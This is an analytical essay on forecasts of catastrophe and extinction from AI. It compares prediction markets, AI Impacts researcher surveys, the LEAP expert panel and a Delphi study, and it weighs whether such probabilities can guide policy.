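None of these scores tests a forecast about 2100. Metaculus launched in 2015, so no resolved question can have run for much more than a decade. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites an analysis by the forecaster niplav, which found that the site's forecasts get less accurate over longer periods. Late revisions also improve the scores, because forecasters on a year-long question can follow the news and update until the last day, and those well-informed answers count towards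 the average. The extinction question has only its earliest answers so far.

The same essay quotes Linch, a forecaster who distrusts the long-range figures, partly because forecasters have little incentive to get them right. Linch adds that some people joke about answering low because there will be no scores if everyone is dead. The joke probably has little effect on the estimates, since few people expect to be alive in 2100 to benefit from their scores. Linch also says that a single comment on the site arguably moved the community's estimates by about 10%. That would worry me less on a question about next month, because we would soon learn whether the comment was right.

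Until November 2024, Metaculus also published a second figure that gave more weight to forecasters with better records. On questions that resolved in 2021, it was barely more accurate than the community median, with a Brier score of 0.107 against 0.108. But its probability of a 95% fall was far lower, at 3.66% against 12.16%. A small gain in accuracy on ordinary questions is weak evidence for dividing the estimate of an extinction-level risk by about three. The weighting helped more on AI questions, but few of those had resolved.

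Questions about smaller, earlier AI disasters could provide more relevant evidence. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of damage before 2032, and a 25% chance that one would kill at least 1,000 people or do at least $200 billion of damage. The outcomes will be some evidence of whether this crowd exaggerates or underestimates the harm AI does, although a failure that kills a thousand people is very different from one that kills a tenth of humanity.

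### Why a market price on extinction is not a probability

Prediction markets are also open to anyone, but traders buy and sell shares instead of stating probabilities. A "Yes" share pays a fixed amount, say $1, if the event happens. Someone who thinks an election result is 60% likely will buy at 50 cents, and trades like this move the price towards the probability traders assign to the event.

A "Yes" share in a market on human extinction pays out only when its owner is dead. Even a trader who is certain that AI will kill everyone has no reason to hold one to the end at any price, so the price should fall towards zero. But the long wait for a payout discourages people from betting on "No", which would push the price of "Yes" down. If "Yes" costs 13 cents, "No" costs 87 cents and pays a dollar in 2100, which is worth only a few cents today. Even someone certain of survival would do better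 to invest the money elsewhere. The price of "Yes" can therefore stay well above zero even if traders don't believe in the risk.

Manifold, which runs mainly on play money, has several markets on AI catastrophe and extinction. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* found prices of 12–13% for AI wiping out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150. Read as probabilities, these prices would imply a risk of about one in eight by 2060 and almost no additional risk over the next ninety years. Traders could in principle profit from inconsistent prices, but the inconsistencies can persist in markets with few traders. On Manifold, an AI disaster that kills at least 10,000 people before 2029 was trading at 56%, and one that kills at least 1,000 was at 55%, even though any disaster that meets the first threshold also meets the second.

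Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction from AI is highly likely, tried to get around the problem with a market on extinction before 2030 that cancels in 2027. Traders then get their stakes back but keep any profit or loss they have already made by trading. This gives people a reason to buy "Yes", but they are betting on whether the price will rise before the market ends. Yudkowsky's market stood at 13%, while an ordinary Manifold market on the same outcome stood at 5%. Either the different incentives or an audience that already shared Yudkowsky's views could explain the gap.

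Another Manifold market, *If humanity survives to 2100*, depends on a poll of experts that its creator plans to hold in that year. The experts would judge what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. Winning traders could collect, because the market resolves only if humanity survives. It stood at 38%, but that is a guess at the opinion of people who will already know that humanity survived. One trader also asked what would happen to the market if its creator had died by then.

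## Expert surveys and standing panels

Unlike open forecasting platforms, where anyone can choose to answer, surveys start from a list of people, so their organisers know whom they asked and how many replied. AI Impacts has surveyed published AI researchers four times since 2016, and the median answer in its latest survey was a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel, LEAP, about a narrower event, AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. In mid-2026 the panel's median expert put the chance at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

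### What AI Impacts asked

For each survey, AI Impacts tries to contact everyone who published in certain leading AI venues the year before. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal, and the number of respondents rose from 738 to 2,778. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers from the new venues had much the same opinions as those from the original two. AI Impacts pays respondents for taking part (about $50 in 2023), but not for accuracy.

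The main question about extinction has three versions, and each respondent gets one at random. The general version asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another names the cause as human inability to control future advanced AI systems, and the third adds a deadline of 100 years. All three cover more than the XPT's extinction question, because an AI takeover that left everyone alive would count if the loss of power was severe and permanent.

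AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but only published the results in September 2026. The table compares it with the 2023 survey. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The risk figures are for the general version of the question.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations | about 20,000 | 19,874 |
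| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median risk | 5% | 10% |
| Mean risk | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 | 2098 |

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean hardly moved. Many people answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few people near the middle change their answers. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how AI Impacts asked the question. In 2024, the share was 51% across the three versions of the main question. The median could therefore have doubled because a tenth of researchers or fewer moved from 5% to 10%.

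The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gives very high answers. In 2024, 26% of respondents put the risk at 25% or more. That group accounts for at least 6.5 percentage points of the 18.2% mean.

Every respondent also answers a question about the chance of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, even though the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved up from 2061 to 2047.

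In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. These researchers mostly expect things to go well but are unsure, though some readers take a 5% or 10% risk estimate as a sign that someone expects disaster.

### How much the wording matters

Changing the wording of the extinction question has a modest effect. In 2023, the median was 5% for both the general version and the version with a 100-year deadline, and 10% for the version about losing control. These medians are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the result. Naming a specific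 danger probably made it easier to imagine, and with so many answers at 5% and 10%, a small shift in the answers would have been enough to double the median.

Wording has a much larger effect on forecasts of timing. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The two dates were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024, though they should be close together because occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ so much. They point out that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that the people asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver.

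Even the format of the answer affects the forecast. People who named the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task gave answers averaging 17 years away. When people instead gave probabilities for fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, their answers put the even chance 34 years away.

Researchers' views on the dangers of powerful AI are probably not firm, given how unsettled their views on its timing are. The close agreement between answers to the extinction questions is weaker evidence of firm views than it seems, because the questions cover similar events in similar ways. None of the three questions used the 1-in-X format with examples of rare events that greatly lowered the public's answers in the XPT's companion survey. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the general public, but few have practice in telling a 5% risk from a 0.5% one.

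### Do worried researchers reply more often?

In December 2024, about nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts wrote to did not reply. If people who worry about AI are more willing to answer, the published figures are too high. A commenter under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) thought this was likely because many AI researchers seem unconcerned about the risks and may never have opened the survey. For example, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions in 2023 and declined to take part. He complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

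Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most invitees did not know there would be questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so very few of them can have left in protest.

About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have put the risk below 5%, the median with them included would be the answer at about the 41st percentile of actual respondents. AI Impacts reports that the answer at the 45th percentile was still 5%, so including these people would probably have changed the median little, if at all.

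People who never opened the survey are a larger problem, because nobody knows what they think. AI Impacts points out that its response rate is normal, citing a review in which the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%. But a normal response rate doesn't rule out bias, since other surveys may be biased too.

As a rough calculation, suppose researchers who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more were twice as likely as others to reply in 2024. They made up 51% of respondents, so they would be about 34% of all the researchers invited. If they were three times as likely to reply, they would still be about 26%. In both cases, the median estimate among everyone invited would be below 10%. In the most extreme case, if none of the nonrespondents would have given 10% or more, researchers with estimates that high would be about 5% of those invited.

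AI Impacts' best evidence against a bias this strong comes from the respondents who had thought least about the subject. It asked how much people had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median was also 5% in 2023. These respondents had at most discussed the subject a few times, and were unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey just to spread a warning. Only about 10% of all respondents said the subject was a particular interest of theirs, which limits how many can have come from the AI safety community.

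This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners inflated the result, but a weaker one to the charge that dismissive researchers stayed away, because removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't add the missing answers of people like Dietterich. And if people who have barely thought about a question give the same answer as people who have, 5% may simply be what many people write when they think something is unlikely but possible.

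AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers invited. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave *higher* risks, so correcting that imbalance would raise the estimate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a similar survey of conference authors in 2019, to which 20% replied. Respondents were more likely to be academics and had fewer citations, but the survey's organisers found no worrying level of response bias. These comparisons are useful but indirect, because people of the same sex, age and university can disagree completely about AI.

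Self-selection can produce very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question before an event, and the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5% in 2023. The wording differed slightly and the audience answered more than two years later, but much of the gap probably comes from who chooses to attend an event on AI risk. The AI Impacts sample is nothing like that audience. Non-response could plausibly have turned a true median of 5% into 10%, but it is unlikely to have produced most of the concern.

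### Who is not in the sample

Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts recruits from. It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the risk estimates. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that made the videos, found interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented, so the interviews are weak evidence of what the average engineer at these companies thinks.

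Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is probably the study by O'Donovan and colleagues that AI Impacts criticises for its 4% response rate. Even if this study and AI Impacts' survey were both representative, their results could both be right, because someone can see a 10% chance of catastrophe decades from now and still worry more about what AI is doing today. AI Impacts' own respondents fit that description. Asked in 2024 about the next thirty years, 83% said that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same about powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

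Building AI and predicting its effects are different skills. Grace and colleagues say their respondents may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors that will shape AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI. The surveys are good evidence that concern about AI is common among the people who develop it, but much weaker evidence that the probability of catastrophe is 10% rather than 2% or 30%.

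### LEAP, a panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, people in the AI industry, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the US public answer alongside them, and the Institute reweights the public's answers to better represent the country. Because LEAP is a standing panel, its organisers can see whether the same person has changed their mind. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, so a change in its median can come from new respondents as well as from new opinions.

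Each wave has its own subject. Recent ones covered robotics, the economy, security and geopolitics, AI research and timelines. The ninth, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was about risk. Many of its questions came in two forms, one for each of two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers but no more than that.
- In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

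The table shows the experts' median estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The Institute kept roughly the XPT's definition of an AI catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
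| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These experts seem less worried than the AI experts in the XPT, whose medians for the same event were 0.35%, 5% and 12%. The XPT's experts made no assumption about progress, yet their figures for 2050 and 2100 are about the same as LEAP's for a world where AI matches the best humans by 2030. The gap probably comes more from who took part than from events between the two surveys, since four years of fast progress would, if anything, have raised the estimates. The XPT recruited people interested in existential risk, while LEAP's experts come from a wider range of fields. Economists, for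 example, may find a catastrophe on this scale less plausible than AI safety researchers do.

Combining the two scenarios into one overall estimate requires deciding how likely each is. Someone who agreed with both medians for 2100 and thought the slow and rapid scenarios were equally likely and the only possibilities would put the risk at 6%. If they gave rapid progress a 20% chance instead, they would put it at 3.6%.

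### Faster progress and greater risk

The forecasts in the table compare two kinds of world that may differ in much more than the speed of AI. They therefore don't show that rapid progress would multiply the risk by five, or that slowing AI down would remove four-fifths of it.

Here is an invented case in which the speed of AI progress has no effect on the risk of catastrophe. Governments and companies are equally likely to be careful or careless, and the risk is 2% in a careful world and 10% in a careless one. But progress is rapid in 80% of careless worlds and only 20% of careful ones, because careless companies skip safety checks. A forecaster who learns that progress was rapid should infer that the world is probably careless and estimate the risk at 8.4%. If progress was slow, the estimate should be 3.6%. The estimate is more than twice as high when progress is rapid, even though slowing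 progress in a careless world would not reduce the risk.

The bias could also go the other way. AI might progress rapidly because researchers have found reliable ways to control it, which would make companies and governments more willing to deploy it. Scenarios with rapid progress would then include many of the safest ones, and the forecasts would understate the harm that speed itself causes.

The cybercrime forecasts suggest that LEAP's experts were making some inferences of this kind. Their median forecast of losses in 2026 was $6 billion higher in the rapid scenario, even though nearly half the year was already over and the scenario is defined by what AI can do in 2030. Part of the difference probably comes from experts inferring that if AI is going to be that powerful by 2030, it must already be more useful to criminals than it appears, though faster progress in the second half of 2026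 might also add to that year's losses.

Some of the difference in catastrophic risk probably reflects a real effect of speed. In their written rationales, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. The Institute claims only that the scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. To isolate the effect, it could ask forecasters to imagine that something unrelated to safety, such as a chance discovery, speeds up AI in the world as it is now. The Covid experiment on reciprocal scoring used a similar instruction for the same reason.

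Even in the rapid scenario, human-level AI may arrive only near the end of the decade, leaving little time for a catastrophe before the 2030 deadline. The experts' 1% probability by 2030 therefore mostly covers years when such systems are still being built, while their 10% by 2100 includes seventy years in which the systems exist.

### How much of the total risk comes from AI

In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, compared with 10% for one caused by AI. The Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. Metaculus forecasters, who did not have to assume either scenario, put AI's share at 25% in June 2026, close to the panel's figure for the slow scenario.

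These shares depend heavily on what people count as caused by AI. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every way a catastrophe could happen, so one without AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a small share thought the other dangers were substantial in their own right.

### Smaller disasters

Wave 9 also included a question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. In the XPT, superforecasters had given lower estimates than AI experts for every AI disaster, but here their estimate was slightly higher. Their low estimates of extinction therefore seem to reflect doubt that harm from AI will grow from 50 deaths to hundreds of millions, rather than a general reluctance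 to believe that AI will hurt people.

If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave even odds that it would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a chance of about 31% by then for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters. The causes they mentioned most were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. These are much more ordinary than most extinction scenarios, which is one reason to be careful about treating a smaller disaster as a test of forecasts of larger ones. A faulty power-grid controller that kills 60 people would resolve this question but be little evidence of whether an AI could defeat an army.

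The panel also forecast how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit would class as authoritarian. Only China and Russia are now classed that way. The median expert expected the number to stay about the same through 2040, but in the rapid scenario gave a 25% chance that it would reach four or more. Some experts thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. The panel's figures for AI catastrophe leave out a lasting loss of democracy, because it could happen without any deaths.

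The median expert and the median superforecaster also each gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released both models.

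### Accuracy so far

No one can yet score LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe, but its forecasts of AI progress are easier to compare with events and with other people's views. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

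Todd's comparison of forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months suggests that the experts have been more accurate than the public, but still too cautious. If LEAP's experts keep making the same mistake, they will tend to underestimate the probability of the rapid scenario.

Readers can use the scenario questions to correct for that mistake without having to decide how dangerous AI is. If someone accepts both of the experts' medians for 2100 and again treats the two scenarios as the only possibilities, raising their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 60% raises their estimate of the risk from 3.6% to 6.8%. Even if they were certain that progress would be rapid, their estimate would be only 10%. A higher estimate requires a reason to think that the experts are wrong about what powerful AI would do, and their slowness to predict benchmark results is a weak reason to think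 so.

The cybercrime forecasts will give an early check on the panel's judgement about harm. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. If the FBI reports $40 billion for 2026, both of the experts' median forecasts will have been far too low. The experts would have misjudged the damage AI does, or crime in general, rather than how capable AI is. That would not prove that they had also underestimated catastrophic risk.

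### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In June 2026, a group led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In that study, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, whereas LEAP's median expert gave AI catastrophe by 2030 a 1% chance at most. Most of this difference comes from how each study defines a catastrophe.

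The Delphi method lets experts revise their opinions without meeting. Each expert gives anonymous ratings and reasons, sees what the others said, and can then change their answers. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, who rated the severity of only the risks they knew well. For each risk, they divided probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The main scenario assumed that organisations and governments would carry on as they were, with no extra measures against AI risks.

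The highest figure for catastrophic harm was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21.0%, followed by concentration of power at 18.0%. Even the figure for false information was 12.8%, which would be very hard to believe if a catastrophe were defined as killing a tenth of humanity.

The study behind MIT's website *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* classes harm as catastrophic if, for example, it kills more than a million people, causes more than $100 billion in financial losses, or does intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. A risk can therefore reach this level, the study's highest, without killing anyone. The website lists ten areas of harm, including privacy, democratic norms and damage to the environment.

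The $100 billion financial threshold is especially low. LEAP's experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progresses slowly. At that rate, one type of crime in one country would cost about $170 billion between 2026 and 2030. AI would cause only part of that, but if losses are added up over the five years, several of the 24 risks could plausibly pass the threshold without anything most people would call a catastrophe.

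| | LEAP, Wave 9 | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | More than 10% of people die, or about 800 million | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
| What the probability covers | All catastrophes caused by AI | One of 24 risks at a time |
| Assumption | Slow or rapid AI progress | No new measures against AI risks, or practical ones |
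| Figure reported | Median | Mean |
| Chance by 2030 | 0.08% or 1% | 21.5% for the highest risk, with no new measures |

Using means also raises the Delphi figures. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the mean answer to the general question was nearly twice the median because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. If the Delphi answers were skewed in the same way, the typical expert's estimates would be well below those Saeri and colleagues report.

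LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage is a better comparison, though still a loose one. The experts seem to have given a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, or about 16% overall. That is close to the Delphi figures, even though 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million. Either the Delphi experts were more worried, or financial and intangible harms account for much of their estimates.

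Saeri and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They note that the XPT's threshold for deaths was about 800 times theirs, and that the different harms at their top level may not be equally bad. They suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale, as they describe it, also has a gap, because the level below catastrophic stops at $10 billion in losses.

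The 24 probabilities also cannot be combined into an overall risk, because the risks overlap and are not independent. For example, an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Eighteen risks with a 10% chance each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 only if they were independent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this overall chance, and they warn readers not to infer it.

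The experts also considered a scenario with "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Their estimates for dangerous capabilities and weapons both fell to 12%, and their estimate for competition between developers fell from 16.6% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the measures unspecified, so one expert may have imagined better testing and another an international treaty. The estimates show that the experts think the risks can be reduced, but not which policies would reduce them.

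Because the experts used the same scale for every risk, the study is better suited to comparing risks than to estimating how likely any of them is. But the order of the five risks with the highest average severity could easily change with another panel, because their scores were all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5 and different experts rated different risks.

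## Whether these probabilities can guide policy

Governments have to decide what to do about AI long before anyone can check a forecast for 2100. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that governments should make those decisions without using probabilities of extinction. They say a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a probability alone isn't one. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would place a heavy burden on some companies and users because of a speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to researchers or companies forecasting extinction risk.

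A forecaster could justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, to a reliable theory, or to their own record of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail for AI extinction.

### No past cases and no theory

Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and changing which drivers they count as similar might change the estimate by about 20%. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

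Good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Scientists can estimate the risk of an asteroid causing human extinction because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI forecasters can't do the same because nobody has a comparable model of technological progress or of how governments will respond to it.

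These probabilities therefore rest on judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. At least three quarters of the superforecasters put the risk at 1% or lower.

The best-known defence of such numbers is Scott Alexander's earlier essay *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He argues that a probability describes the balance between possible outcomes, not the amount of evidence behind it. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and 50% is also the right answer for a coin biased in an unknown direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask that separately. Like Mellers and colleagues, Alexander finds numbers clearer than words.

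Alexander also denies that people know nothing relevant about AI. Most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason to start with a low probability, but AI is more likely to do so than a trivial invention such as a new nutcracker. His estimate is 20% by 2100.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks probabilities must be based on frequencies, but Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander that they don't have to be. They object that nobody can justify a particular figure. Alexander's argument doesn't provide that justification, since both 0.38% and 20% are higher than the risk from a walnut cracker and lower than even odds.

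His most persuasive example also depends on a track record, which nobody has on extinction. If Samotsvety puts the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, an oil trader who relies on its forecasts will do better over time than one who guesses. We know this because Samotsvety has a good record on questions of that kind.

### How long accuracy lasts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little he could use. Many old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Most forecasters hadn't stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple method to compare their forecasts with.

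Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 forecasters estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 34 who took part in 1997 also forecast changes to national borders. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. Specialists are people whose work had dealt with the subject.

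| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell over longer horizons, but at 25 years both specialists and other forecasters still beat a forecast of no change. On average, specialists gave a 72% chance to the countries that became declared nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. So at least some people can forecast some world affairs decades ahead.

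The evidence is thin, though. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and Tetlock and colleagues had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and enter zero for any probability closer to zero than to 10%, so 0.38% and 3% would both have been recorded as zero. About 65% of their answers were zero.

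The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 25 years. Specialists in nuclear proliferation gave 11% on average and the others gave 18%. No one used them, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if someone had. A good forecasting record from a period without a disaster is therefore weak evidence about who best understands the risk of one.

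### Can anyone test skill at tiny probabilities?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that scoring can't detect people who exaggerate small risks. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One reports them exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%. They estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get a better logarithmic score, and a trillion for the Brier score.

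Those numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer *different* questions, and luck in which events happen outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical whenever the true probability was 1% or more, and most of the luck would cancel out. The number of questions needed would then fall to about 100,000 under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would involve probabilities below 1%, so an organiser who asked only about events that unlikely would need about 1,000 questions in total.

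Larger exaggerations would show up sooner. If one person gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, another gives each a probability of one in a million, and none happens, the evidence favours the second person's estimates by about 20 to 1.

Researchers could test skill at forecasting rare events if they found enough of them to ask about, and the Forecasting Research Institute is working on better ways to forecast such events. It would be harder to show that this skill carries over to AI extinction. An excellent record of predicting elections wouldn't make someone's prediction that aliens will land within a year more believable. Skill at forecasting rare industrial accidents might be just as irrelevant to AI extinction, so this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still stands.

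They also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Their other reason is weaker. They argue that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates of rare events so heavily that an unsure forecaster does best by reporting a number towards the high end of their range. But the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of that range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or almost zero should report 1%, which is also the right number for calculating expected deaths.

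### Figures as a starting point

Karger defends publishing the figures even though, as he told Rodriguez and Harris, superforecasters and experts might both be wrong. People at congressional hearings and policy workshops already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely give the probability they are assuming. With published estimates, someone can explain why they are more or less worried than the XPT's experts. The organisers spent about six months on definitions so that people who disagreed would be disagreeing about the same event.

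Two people can both declare that the risk is serious when one means 2% and the other 40%. This is a strong reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that experts should drop the numbers and simply make such a declaration. But a number can help people argue without justifying a law. Karger compares the figures to the surveys of inflation forecasts that economists have run since the 1960s, but inflation forecasters soon learn how wrong they were, and people forecasting an AI catastrophe don't.

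### Two policies and two forecasts

Whether the figures matter for a decision depends on the policy. With eight billion people alive, a 0.38% risk of extinction implies about 30 million expected deaths, and a 3% risk implies 240 million. Here are two invented policies, judged by a government that will spend $2 million to save a life:

| | Reporting scheme for AI accidents | Long freeze on AI development |
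|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10 billion | $20 trillion |
| Share of the extinction risk it removes | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected lives saved if the risk is 0.38% | 30,400 | 3 million |
| Expected lives saved if the risk is 3% | 240,000 | 24 million |
| Lives it must save to be worth the cost | 5,000 | 10 million |
| Lowest risk at which it is worth the cost | 0.06% | 1.25% |

The reporting scheme is justified under either forecast, so the government can adopt it without deciding who is right. The freeze is justified only if the AI experts are closer to the truth. Karger recommends this kind of check, and he thinks people should be much less confident in a conclusion that changes when 3% replaces 0.3%.

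Narayanan and Kapoor set a stricter test, favouring policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. The reporting scheme would pass only if it had other benefits, such as preventing ordinary accidents. They would reject the freeze, partly because they think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that when they thought everything else about the subject was so uncertain.

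The effect of a policy can matter as much as the size of the risk. The freeze would be worth its cost under both forecasts if it removed half the risk, but under neither if it removed 2% of it.

A government that rejects the freeze because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 1.25%, even if no one states a number. It could also reject the freeze on principle, because it thinks such a disputed risk can't justify so severe a restriction. That position is coherent, but it concerns the limits of state power and doesn't show that the risk is small.

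The calculations leave out everyone who might be born later. Including them would multiply the expected loss. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny probability of it would outweigh every other concern.

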